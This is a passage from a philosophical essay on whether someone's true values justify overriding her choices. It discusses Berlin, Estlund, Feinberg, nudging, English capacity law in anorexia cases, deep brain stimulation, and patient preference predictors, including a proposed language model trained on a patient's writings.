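The clipboard trick raises a different difficulty for Moran. A participant who reads the reversed statement, thinks about surveillance and argues for it may be making up her mind as she does so. In that case, her second answer is as much an avowal as her first. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of these new opinions might have lasted if nobody had told the participants about the trick. An avowal can therefore be genuine and still depend on something as trivial as a slip of paper, so an avowal alone isn't enough to treat a value as settled.

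### Freedom for the real self

Neither knowing what Anna values nor being able to settle it gives anyone the right to control her life. People have often argued as if it did, and the idea of a true self has made the argument easier. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin described how in a lecture of 1958, *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1969). He distinguished negative liberty, which is the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. He had no quarrel with the wish to be one's own master, but he thought that it could lead to tyranny in stages:

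1. A person wants her decisions to depend on herself and not on outside forces.
2. She notices that her own passions can master her too. She begins to think of herself as two selves, one that controls and one that needs controlling.
3. She identifies the controlling self with reason, or with her "higher nature", and calls it her real self. The other is a bundle of impulses.
4. Some thinkers then identify the real self with something larger than her, such as a church, a nation or a state.
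5. When this larger body forces her to obey, they say that her real self is getting what it wants. She is therefore free, however hard she struggles.

Berlin accepted that it can be right to force people, for the sake of justice or public health, to do what they would do willingly if they were better informed. He thought this truth made the argument plausible. A ruler who says this claims only that people wouldn't resist if they were as wise as he is. He claims much more if he says that they already want it, because a hidden rational will inside them has chosen it. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what someone would choose if she were different as what she actually chooses. Anna's husband would make the same mistake, even without a church or state behind him, if he declined the ward in her name and told her that she had really declined it herself.

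Berlin's warning doesn't show that there are no true values, and it has little force against a desire that someone openly endorses, like the unwilling addict's desire to be clean. The danger is greater with an idealized self, because nobody can ask the perfectly informed Anna what she thinks, so anyone who claims to speak for her is hard to prove wrong.

Interfering with Anna doesn't make her freer, even if it serves a desire she certainly has. A man may truly want to give more to famine relief, and be ashamed that he doesn't, but his neighbour still has no permission to take the money from his wallet. Wanting an outcome is different from authorizing somebody else to bring it about. Berlin insisted that freedom given up for another good is still lost, even if the other good is worth it. Someone who interferes with Anna therefore has to justify the freedom he takes from her, and can't do so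 by claiming to make her freer.

### Right, but not in charge

Charles Taylor thought Berlin's allies had reacted too strongly. In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), he argued that we can't measure freedom by counting restrictions. Communist Albania had banned religion, but it had so few traffic lights that its citizens may have met fewer restrictions in a day than Londoners did. We still consider Londoners freer, because worship matters more to people than driving without stopping at junctions. But once we admit that some purposes matter more than others, we must also admit that obstacles to the important ones can lie inside a person. A man's spite may keep damaging the relationship he cares about most, and he may not recognize it as spite. Taylor concluded that a person is not the final authority on whether her desires are authentic or whether she is free.

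Taylor denied that this makes an official the final authority instead. People differ in what fulfils them, so no government could have a doctrine for correcting everyone. He allowed that someone who knows us well and is wiser than we are may be in a position to advise us.

This is a good reply to a government with a theory of human fulfilment, but like Mill's argument, it relies mostly on the government's ignorance. Anna's husband has known her for twenty years and needs no general theory. To explain why he may only advise her, we need a reason that would still apply if he were right.

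In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which they are. But he argues that it doesn't follow that those people have authority over the rest of us. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from being right to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy.

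Estlund used the argument against the economist Bryan Caplan's suggestion that economists should have more say in economic policy because they know more about it. Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) explains that this conclusion needs a further premise connecting expertise with authority. Estlund thinks reasonable citizens could doubt that premise even if the economists were right, and that this would be enough to make it unjustified to expect everyone to accept the economists' rule. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he adds that the question isn't rhetorical, because it sometimes has a satisfactory answer. A parent can give one about a small child, and a captain can give one about her ship.

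The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued, roughly, that one person has authority over another if the second would better act on the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's orders than by judging for herself. If Anna's husband plans her evenings better than she does, he seems to have authority over them. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter describes Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz doesn't distinguish clearly enough between expertise and legitimate authority. If Anna ignores a good physiotherapist's advice about her back, she may be foolish, but she hasn't disobeyed anybody. Raz also added the condition that authority must not cover matters on which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. How to divide one's life between work and family is a very clear example, so even on Raz's account Anna's husband probably lacks authority over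 it.

### Choices that are not voluntary enough

None of this forbids all interference for a person's own good. Mill thought that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. Joel Feinberg built a general theory on cases like this in *Harm to Self* (1986). On his view, the state may stop a competent adult from harming himself only if his choice is substantially non-voluntary, or if temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is.

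Feinberg gave the example of a man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs. If he thinks it is salt, we may knock the spoon from his hand, because he hasn't chosen to eat arsenic. If he knows what it is, we should still stop him for a while, since people who eat poison are usually disturbed or mistaken about something. But if he turns out to be calm, informed and under no pressure, Feinberg thought we must let him decide. The more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more voluntary it has to be before others must allow it.

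This test is easier to apply than a test for true values, because we can ask whether the man was misinformed, drunk, threatened or rushed without finding out what matters most to him. A choice can pass even if it conflicts with his values. If Anna is well rested and knows exactly what she will give up when she signs up for a seventieth hour of work, her choice is voluntary enough, and on Feinberg's view her values don't give the state a reason to stop her.

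The two tests aren't entirely independent, however. Compulsion makes a choice less voluntary, and we may regard the unwilling addict as compelled partly because he disowns the craving. A willing addict with the same craving would be harder to describe as compelled. Beth is also a harder case, because she is calm and well informed when she cancels her walking holiday. Anyone who thinks her choice is less than voluntary is probably relying on a view about whose values she is acting on.

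### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a kind of interference that people can easily refuse. They recommend presenting options so that people tend to choose the better one, for example by making it the default. They say that such nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein compares a nudge to a satellite navigation device, which may find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose where to go.

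The standard works well when people already know what they want. In one of Sunstein's examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but keeps forgetting, so he is glad when his doctor sends him reminders. It also works for Ted, who wishes he had never started smoking and quits when the government puts photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets.

Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden disagree about how many people are like Ted. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70 per cent said yes. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replied that almost anyone could say yes to such a broad question, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He suggested looking at how many people use devices that restrain them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had introduced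 a button that let gamblers lock themselves out, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is one account in 900 each week, but it could be nearly 6 per cent in a year if no account was locked twice, and most of the firm's customers may have had no problem to begin with.

The standard is least helpful when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose default health insurance is a cheap basic plan. In a parallel world, her default is an expensive, comprehensive plan. In each world she likes the plan she has and doesn't want to switch, so whoever sets the default can truthfully say that she approves. Sunstein accepts that her judgment isn't enough to choose between the two plans, though it would rule out any plan she came to dislike. To choose among the rest, he would look directly at her welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively.

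Sugden doubts that Mary's approval would even be stable. He discusses another of Sunstein's examples, in which a patient, Thomas, agrees to an operation after his doctor emphasizes what he would lose without it. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that emphasizes the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgment depends on what he has just read, we can't use it to decide what he should read. Asking what he would prefer without any such influence would be preference purification again, and Hausman argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that people don't have the stable ranking this requires.

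It also matters when we ask for the person's judgment. If only the later judgment counts, the reluctant man whom a government manipulated into adopting a child counts as better off, because he ended up glad. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) considers asking both before and after. This would protect the reluctant man and still allow some nudges that change people's minds, such as vivid warnings that persuade a driver to stop using his phone at the wheel, provided he would have agreed beforehand if he had understood the danger. But it gives the earlier self a veto, so the 25-year-old who cares nothing about old age could block a nudge that she would be thankful for at seventy.

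Pettigrew points out that the person who nudges has to make judgments of his own, because the standard is what people would say if they were free of irrational habits of thought. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into her pension and would pay £200 if she cared more about her distant future. An official who nudges her towards £200 can claim her approval only if he treats her lack of concern as a bias, and experts disagree about whether it is one. He should also ask her whether she approves of being nudged, since a woman who values making her own decisions may be glad to have the larger pension but not glad that someone steered her into it.

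### What Anna's husband, employer and government may do

Suppose Anna is about to accept the ward, and her husband, the hospital and the government are all rightly sure that she values her children more than her work.

Anna's husband may tell her what he thinks, remind her of what she said last month and ask her to wait a week before answering. He may also refuse to cover any more of her evenings at home. That would put pressure on her, but the evenings are his too, and he is entitled to a say in how the family lives. He may not hide the hospital's letter or answer it for her. Anna could give him more authority by asking him in advance to turn down any post that would mean more nights away. He could then answer Estlund's question by pointing to her request, rather than to how well he understands her.

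The hospital has authority over its own rota. It may limit everyone's hours because tired surgeons make mistakes, or give the ward to a better candidate. It also needs some rule about leave, so it doesn't wrong Anna by booking her leave automatically and letting her cancel it. But it would wrong her by passing her over for the ward because it was sure she would rather be with her children. Employers have often treated mothers this way and thought it considerate. Even when they are right about what a particular woman values, she has the authority to decide what she will give up for it.

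The government has the most power over Anna, though it knows her least well. On Feinberg's view, it may not cut her hours for her own good, since her choice is voluntary. It may have other reasons for a limit, such as the safety of patients. Mill described another in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He imagined workers who would all prefer a nine-hour day to a ten-hour one, although each of them would gain by working ten hours while the others worked nine. A law could give them the nine-hour day they could not secure individually. If surgeons work seventy hours only because nobody who works fifty is offered a ward, a limit on hours might serve Anna's values without anyone overruling her. But the case for that limit would depend on what surgeons in general want and would vote for, and being certain of what Anna values would add almost nothing to it.

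## Deciding for a patient in medicine and law

A patient has a legal right to refuse an operation, even one that would save her life, as long as she has decision-making capacity, the legal and clinical status of being able to make a particular decision for herself. If she lacks capacity, somebody else has to decide and will need some idea of what she would want. Capacity is not supposed to depend on what a patient values, but in some illnesses doctors have found it hard to separate a patient's capacity from her values.

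### Four abilities

American doctors usually look for four abilities, which Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum distilled from court rulings. As Hermann and colleagues set them out, a patient must be able to do the following:

- understand information about her illness and the possible treatments;
- appreciate that she has the illness, and that treatment could help her in particular;
- reason with the information, comparing the risks and benefits of her options;
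- express a choice.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, has a similar list. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it, or communicate a decision. Capacity concerns one decision at a time, so someone who can't manage her investments may still be able to refuse a flu jab. The most widely used instrument for assessing capacity is an interview called the MacCAT-T. According to *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, the clinician assesses how the patient decides rather than what she decides.

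Hermann and colleagues imagine a man who needs at least two weeks in hospital but refuses because he would have to leave his house plants, his dearest companions. He accepts that his health may suffer. If he has the four abilities, the decision is his, even if his doctor thinks the reason is terrible. People disagree deeply about how to live, and if a doctor could infer incapacity from a bad choice, patients would have a right to refuse only when their doctors agreed with them. Under the 2005 Act, nobody should be treated as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise.

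In 2015 the Court of Protection, which rules on decisions for people who may lack capacity, heard the case of a woman it called C. She had damaged her kidneys by taking an overdose and was refusing dialysis that would probably have let her recover. C had valued glamour and excitement all her life. She thought she had lost her "sparkle", and she didn't want to be old and poor. The hospital argued that she couldn't weigh her good prognosis. Mr Justice MacDonald found that she had weighed it but had given more importance to other things, so she was entitled to refuse. She died soon afterwards.

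The four abilities seem less adequate when a patient cares about nothing. Harcarik and colleagues describe a severely depressed patient who doesn't mind whether he lives or dies. He understands his treatment, can explain the consequences of refusing it, and refuses because he sees no reason to do anything. He may pass the same test as C. But C had values, which other people thought shallow, while this patient has none behind his refusal for a doctor to respect.

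### Anorexia

Anorexia nervosa can be fatal, and for some patients being thin matters more than staying alive. Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents for *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*. The patients showed no problem with capacity on the MacCAT-T, but the interviews revealed difficulties with thinking and changes in what mattered to them. Some had stopped caring about other parts of their lives, and some had come to regard anorexia as part of who they were.

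Tan and colleagues called such values pathological, meaning that they come from the disorder rather than the person. They suggested that these values can undermine a patient's competence to refuse treatment even if she understands everything her doctor tells her.

Some patients fail the ordinary test. A dangerously thin woman who believes that she is fat doesn't appreciate her condition. *First, do no harm* argues that patients with anorexia are often good at listing the risks of refusing treatment but fail to see how those risks apply to them. The notion of pathological values matters most for a patient who accepts that she is starving and may die but still refuses to gain weight.

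Elzakkers, Danner and colleagues (2018), in *Mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa*, studied 70 women with severe anorexia. Experienced psychiatrists judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. Yager, Gaudiani and Treem (2022), in *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, report the corresponding MacCAT-T results as 43 and 25, which add up to only 68 women. Diminished capacity was associated with low weight, less appreciation of the illness, previous treatment, poor social functioning and difficulty in switching between ways of thinking.

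Clinicians and the MacCAT-T agreed less often than a reader might infer from these totals. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (Takimoto, 2022) reports that 48 per cent of the women whose capacity clinicians judged to be diminished, about a dozen, had full capacity by the MacCAT-T. The instrument found diminished capacity in 25 women, so clinicians must have judged about a dozen of those capable. The two methods therefore disagreed about roughly a third of the women.

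Takimoto also sent doctors who treat eating disorders a description of a patient who was refusing treatment. Of the 223 who replied, from Japan, Britain and the United States, 31 thought she had full capacity, 123 thought her capacity was diminished and 69 thought she had none. They had all read the same facts, so they must have differed about how to interpret them or what capacity requires. Among the British and American doctors, 77 per cent of those who thought she lacked capacity considered pathological values important in such assessments, compared with 57 per cent of the others. Among doctors who thought she could still decide, 37 of 55 in the United States would have respected her refusal, but only 7 of 41 in Japan would have.

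### Whether a value can be a symptom

One objection to the notion of pathological values is that it is circular. An intense fear of becoming fat is one of the criteria for diagnosing anorexia. If that fear also disqualifies a patient from refusing food, the diagnosis nearly settles the question of capacity before anyone assesses her. Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) quotes an observer who had this worry at a 2024 hearing about a woman called Pam. The observer wondered whether "NO patient with anorexia" could be found to have capacity, since Pam had put her case so eloquently and the psychiatrists had struggled to say what was wrong with it.

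The post replies that anorexia affects a person's thinking about food and weight far more than her thinking about other subjects. That would explain Pam's eloquence, but it would also mean that she can never make the one decision she has come to court to defend. Barnes objected to the same kind of circular reasoning in judgments about disabled people's contentment.

Doctors can partly avoid circular reasoning if they have evidence that doesn't depend on the value itself. Starvation affects the brain, and if a patient can't switch between rules in a puzzle about coloured shapes, anyone can confirm it, whatever they think about thinness. But in the study of 70 women, poor switching was associated with diminished capacity, not shown to cause it, and many people who think rigidly run their own lives.

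The second objection is that doctors would no longer be neutral about what patients value. If a pathological value is any value that a disorder caused, the test may exclude some good ones. A man might become generous during an episode of mania and stay generous for the rest of his life. If the value must also be bad, doctors have to judge its content, which the four abilities were meant to prevent. Grisso and Appelbaum replied that no new test is needed, because most of these patients hold distorted beliefs and therefore fail to appreciate their situation. Hermann and colleagues think this reply confuses beliefs with values. A woman can be wrong about whether she is fat, but if she knows her weight and wants to keep it there, she has not made that kind of mistake.

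Tan and colleagues can also point out that patients who recover tend to stop placing a high value on thinness. Bergamin, Luigjes and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, argue that we should therefore judge whether a motive is authentic over a long period rather than at one moment. After some months of treatment, a woman who would have died to stay thin may no longer endorse that wish. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, note that patients can also change their minds about having been forced into treatment.

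This is better evidence than Beth's gratitude to the dean, because feeding a starving person restores abilities she needs whatever she values. But it is still selective, because, as Yager and colleagues point out, doctors remember the patients who thanked them and may not count those who died despite compulsory treatment. In one series of 109 patients under compulsion, clinicians ended 24 per cent of the orders because the treatment wasn't helping.

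### What patients say about it

Many patients describe anorexia as separate from their real selves, others say it is part of a single self, and some hold both views. *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017) describes a study in which 18 patients each wrote two letters to their anorexia, one as a friend and one as an enemy. They thanked it as a friend for making them feel safe, skilled and confident, and accused it as an enemy of tricking them, losing them their friends and wasting their time. In another study, 27 of 36 Norwegian women said the benefits of anorexia got in the way of their wish to recover.

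A few patients in *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* complained instead that they could no longer tell what they valued. One, Shauna, said she felt as if she wore two masks and had lost track of the things she used to love. Her doctor can't find out which values are really hers just by asking, because she doesn't know either.

Psychiatrists tend to be more certain. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, a British survey from 2008, found that 72 per cent of respondents agreed that an anorexia patient's refusal of treatment doesn't fully reflect her true wishes. They may be right about most of their patients. But like other observers, they may be reading in their own values, since nearly every psychiatrist thinks that eating is good.

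A refusal can also have a source outside the illness. In 2022 Yager and two colleagues defended a diagnosis of "terminal" anorexia for patients over 30 who have persisted with good care, have capacity, and decide to stop treatment knowing that they will die. They compared such a patient to someone with kidney failure who refuses dialysis. Elwyn, who had been ill since the age of eight, objected in *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* (2023). Clinicians had repeatedly told Elwyn that death was weeks, months or a few years away. At times these predictions, rather than Elwyn's actual condition, made treatment seem futile. A doctor whose patient calls treatment hopeless should therefore find out whether the patient is repeating what another doctor said.

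Two invented patients with anorexia, Ruth and Clare, will help to compare the remaining proposals. Both know that they may die. Ruth has been ill for a year. She calls anorexia a bully and has decided to accept a feeding tube so that she can finish her degree, but whenever the nurse brings it, Ruth panics and sends her away. Clare has been ill for twenty years and calmly refuses the tube. She has chosen her job and friends to suit the way she eats, and she says that without anorexia she would be someone else.

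### Valuing as an ability

Instead of judging whether a patient's values are healthy, Harcarik and colleagues would ask whether she is able to value. Illness can damage each of the four parts of valuing that they distinguish:

- The depressed patient who doesn't mind whether he lives has no relevant values to use.
- A man who wants treatment but is terrified of needles may lose sight of everything except the needle.
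- A patient with schizophrenia agrees to a pacemaker when a reassuring senior cardiologist explains it, then refuses for two days whenever a junior one comes to take him to theatre. His mood decides for him.
- A person with an addiction may conclude that he should not use a drug and then give in to the impulse.

None of this alone is enough to take away a patient's right to decide. Harcarik and colleagues add that the impairment must be substantial, since everyone sometimes acts against their own values, and that it must come from some dysfunction of the mind or brain. The second condition guards against doctors mistaking an unusual value for an inability to value.

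The proposal works well for Ruth. She has reached a conclusion from her own values but can't act on it, so a nurse who helped her through the panic would be helping her do what she had decided. Clare is harder to classify. She has values, knows what they are and acts on them. A doctor might say that fear has cut her off from older values, such as her love of travel at eighteen. But a fear that blocks a value and a fear that outweighs it can lead to the same refusal. To tell them apart, the doctor would have to find out whether Clare can still feel drawn to travel and give reasons for forgoing it. If she can, the ability seems intact.

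Jennifer Hawkins, whose view Harcarik and colleagues discuss, openly gives up neutrality. Hawkins holds that a patient can lack capacity if she has a condition known to make serious mistakes about her own good more likely, and there is good evidence that she is making one. This test would probably cover Clare as well as Ruth. It also has the merit that a doctor who overrules Clare on this ground has to admit that he thinks she is wrong about her own good, and can't claim to be carrying out her real wishes.

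### A choice between mania and disability

Some treatments change what a patient wants. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a current to part of the brain, often to relieve Parkinson's disease. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and other Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man who had this treatment. It helped him move again, but he later became manic, ran up large debts and didn't think anything was wrong. Drugs failed to control the mania. Adjusting the stimulation stopped it but left him too disabled to leave his bed. He could live clear-headed in a nursing home or able to move about in a psychiatric hospital.

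The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, when they judged him able to decide. He chose to have it turned on and went to the psychiatric hospital.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, offer a test that helps explain why the doctors turned the stimulator off before asking. On their view, a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs she holds that fit together. A value can change completely and still be hers, as long as she can make sense of the change in light of other things she already cared about. Their example is Ebenezer Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*, who stops being a miser when ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised. Scrooge already dreaded dying that way, so the ghosts gave him a reason he could recognize. If they had rewired his brain while he slept, his new generosity would not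 have been connected in this way to what he already cared about.

Pugh and colleagues also distinguish between traits and values. A 70-year-old man became hypersexual under stimulation and was dismayed by it afterwards. He could still decide, by his own standards, whether being able to move was worth the embarrassment. Stimulation can also make a patient apathetic. If she then says she is happy to continue because she no longer cares about the side effects, the treatment has changed the standards she judges it by, and her doctors should give her answer less weight.

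The manic man's agreement would have been suspect for the same reason. With the stimulator off, he decided according to values he had held earlier in his life. The coherence test doesn't imply that the values he acted on when manic were his own. He could consent to the mania because the stimulator let him walk, without endorsing anything he would do while manic. Lying helpless in bed when he was asked may also have changed his choice, but with the stimulator on or off, he would have been in one of the two conditions he was judging.

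The coherence test does not give the same answer for every patient with anorexia. Pugh and colleagues think that someone who has been ill for many years may have built a coherent character around the wish to stay thin, in which case the wish can be authentically hers. To decide, they would ask for her reasons and how those reasons fit with the rest of what she values and believes, rather than what she feels at one moment. The test helps least when a patient has two coherent sets of values, because any value she uses to choose between them already belongs to one of them.

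For such patients, Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill suggested treating the more widely shared set of values as the truer one. Pugh and colleagues object that this covertly introduces paternalism. A doctor who thinks Clare would be better off eating can say so, but he shouldn't cite the fact that most people like eating as evidence of who Clare is.

| Proposal | Ruth, who calls the illness a bully | Clare, who calls it part of herself |
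|---|---|---|
| Four abilities | probably able to decide | probably able to decide |
| Pathological values | capacity in doubt | capacity in doubt |
| Ability to value | impaired, because she can't act on her own conclusion | apparently intact |
| Hawkins | lacks capacity if refusing is a serious mistake about her own good | the same |
| Coherence | the refusal is not authentically hers | the refusal may be authentically hers |

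The last row concerns authenticity rather than capacity. A court could accept that Clare's refusal expresses who she is and still find that she can't weigh the alternatives.

### What judges do

English judges have usually found that patients with anorexia lack capacity to decide about being fed. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* examines three such rulings, Re E, Re L and Ms X. In Re E (2012), Mr Justice Peter Jackson held that the woman's fear of gaining weight left her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating, because the compulsion to avoid calories was "the card that trumps all others".

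That can't be the whole explanation. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion also has a consideration that trumps all others, and courts let her refuse. The judge could reply that the Witness would defend her refusal when calm, whereas E was gripped by fear. E was smiling and laughing during one conversation but began to cry when someone mentioned gaining weight. This distinction is reasonable, and it fits Ruth better than Clare.

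Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, whoever decides for a patient who lacks capacity must act in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her if she had capacity, and any relevant written statement she made while she had it. The Act doesn't rank these, so a judge has to decide how much weight to give a present wish that conflicts with an older value.

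The judge authorized force-feeding in Re E, but the judges in Re L and Ms X decided against it. In 2020 Mrs Justice Roberts considered the case of a patient called AB, whom she found intelligent and articulate. She ruled that AB lacked capacity to decide about her treatment, so her refusal was not binding, but that forcing a tube on her against her wishes was not in her best interests. In *Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust V AB*, Watkins discusses how the judgment dealt with AB's values.

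These decisions can change, as the case of a young woman called Patricia shows. In 2023 Mr Justice Moor ruled that doctors should not feed her against her wishes. In 2025 her family asked the court to reconsider, and Mrs Justice Arbuthnot lifted the earlier orders so that she could be treated in a specialist unit even if she objected. Separately, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors to detain some patients and treat their mental disorder whether or not they have capacity, and feeding can count as treatment for anorexia.

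Courts sometimes respect a patient's values even when they are bound up with illness. In 2015 Peter Jackson, the judge who had decided Re E, heard the case of Mr B, a 73-year-old man with schizophrenia who was refusing to have an infected foot amputated. Mr B heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, and the judge agreed that he lacked capacity. But after visiting him in hospital, the judge ruled against the operation, describing Mr B's religious beliefs as "an intrinsic part of who he is". Those beliefs had been bound up with his illness for decades. If they could still carry weight, Clare's twenty years should count for something too. The cases do differ, because food might restore much of what Clare has lost, while nothing was likely to cure Mr B.

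The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. In 2014 the committee that monitors it said that states must not use assessments of mental capacity to deny people the legal right to decide, and should instead support them in making decisions. The committee added that if nobody can establish what a person wants even after significant efforts, those around her should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on her best interests.

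This protects Mr B well, but it gives less guidance when someone's will and preferences diverge, as Ruth's do. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed that a person's will consists of her deeper and more lasting commitments, while her preferences are what she is inclined towards now. On his view, her will should normally prevail when the two conflict. Ruth's doctors could then use the tube, but they would be relying on a distinction between true and apparent values in a system meant to stop professionals from overruling disabled people on such grounds.

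### Guessing what a patient would choose

When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually turn to her relatives. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and their relatives or other representatives tried to predict their answers. The representatives were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

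Representatives may misjudge a patient's wishes partly because they consult their own. In a 2001 study, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found that representatives' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patient's. Anna's sister and her colleague would probably make the same mistake if they had to decide for a patient.

A crude rule can predict patients' choices about as well as their relatives can. In 2007 Shalowitz and two colleagues tested a rule that assumes people want a treatment if it has at least a 1 per cent chance of leaving them able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios they could score, the rule and the relatives were each right about 78 per cent of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's choice from the choices of people who resemble her in characteristics such as age,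 sex and religion.

Critics answer that a patient has a right to be treated as herself and not as a typical woman of 45. The fact that 80 per cent of similar women would want an operation is not a reason specific to her, and she may have differed from such women all her life. But a husband who projects his own wishes on to his wife isn't treating her as an individual either. Rid and Wendler's predictor might be most useful as a check on him, provided that he could still explain why she was an exception.

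In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalized version. They would train a language model on things the patient herself had written or chosen, such as emails, social media posts and earlier medical decisions, to predict what she would want. This addresses the complaint about averages, but what someone wrote has to be interpreted, like the rest of her behaviour. A model trained on Ruth's messages from the past year might predict what the bully wants. If her doctors left that year out, they would be deciding for themselves which Ruth was the real one.

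It is also hard to say what would count as a correct prediction. Researchers can compare a model's prediction with what a person says while she is well, but people's answers depend on how a question is asked and may change once they are ill. Even if a model perfectly predicted which box Anna would tick on a form, her doctors might learn little about what she values.

Suppose Anna, a surgeon, is unconscious after a car crash. One operation gives her the best chance of surviving but will leave a tremor that ends her career. Another would spare her hands but carries a somewhat greater risk of death. Her sister is sure she would choose to live for her children. Her colleague is sure she couldn't bear to stop operating. A model trained on her emails, most of which are about patients, might predict that she would choose to save her hands, but only because she talks to her children at home rather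 than emailing them.

Under the 2005 Act, the doctors should consult people close to Anna about her wishes and values, and then decide what is in her best interests. Being her husband does not give him the power to decide. He would have that power if Anna had signed a lasting power of attorney for health naming him, and he would then have to consider what she valued. She could reasonably choose him even if she knew a model would guess better, because she might care who decides for her as well as what they decide.
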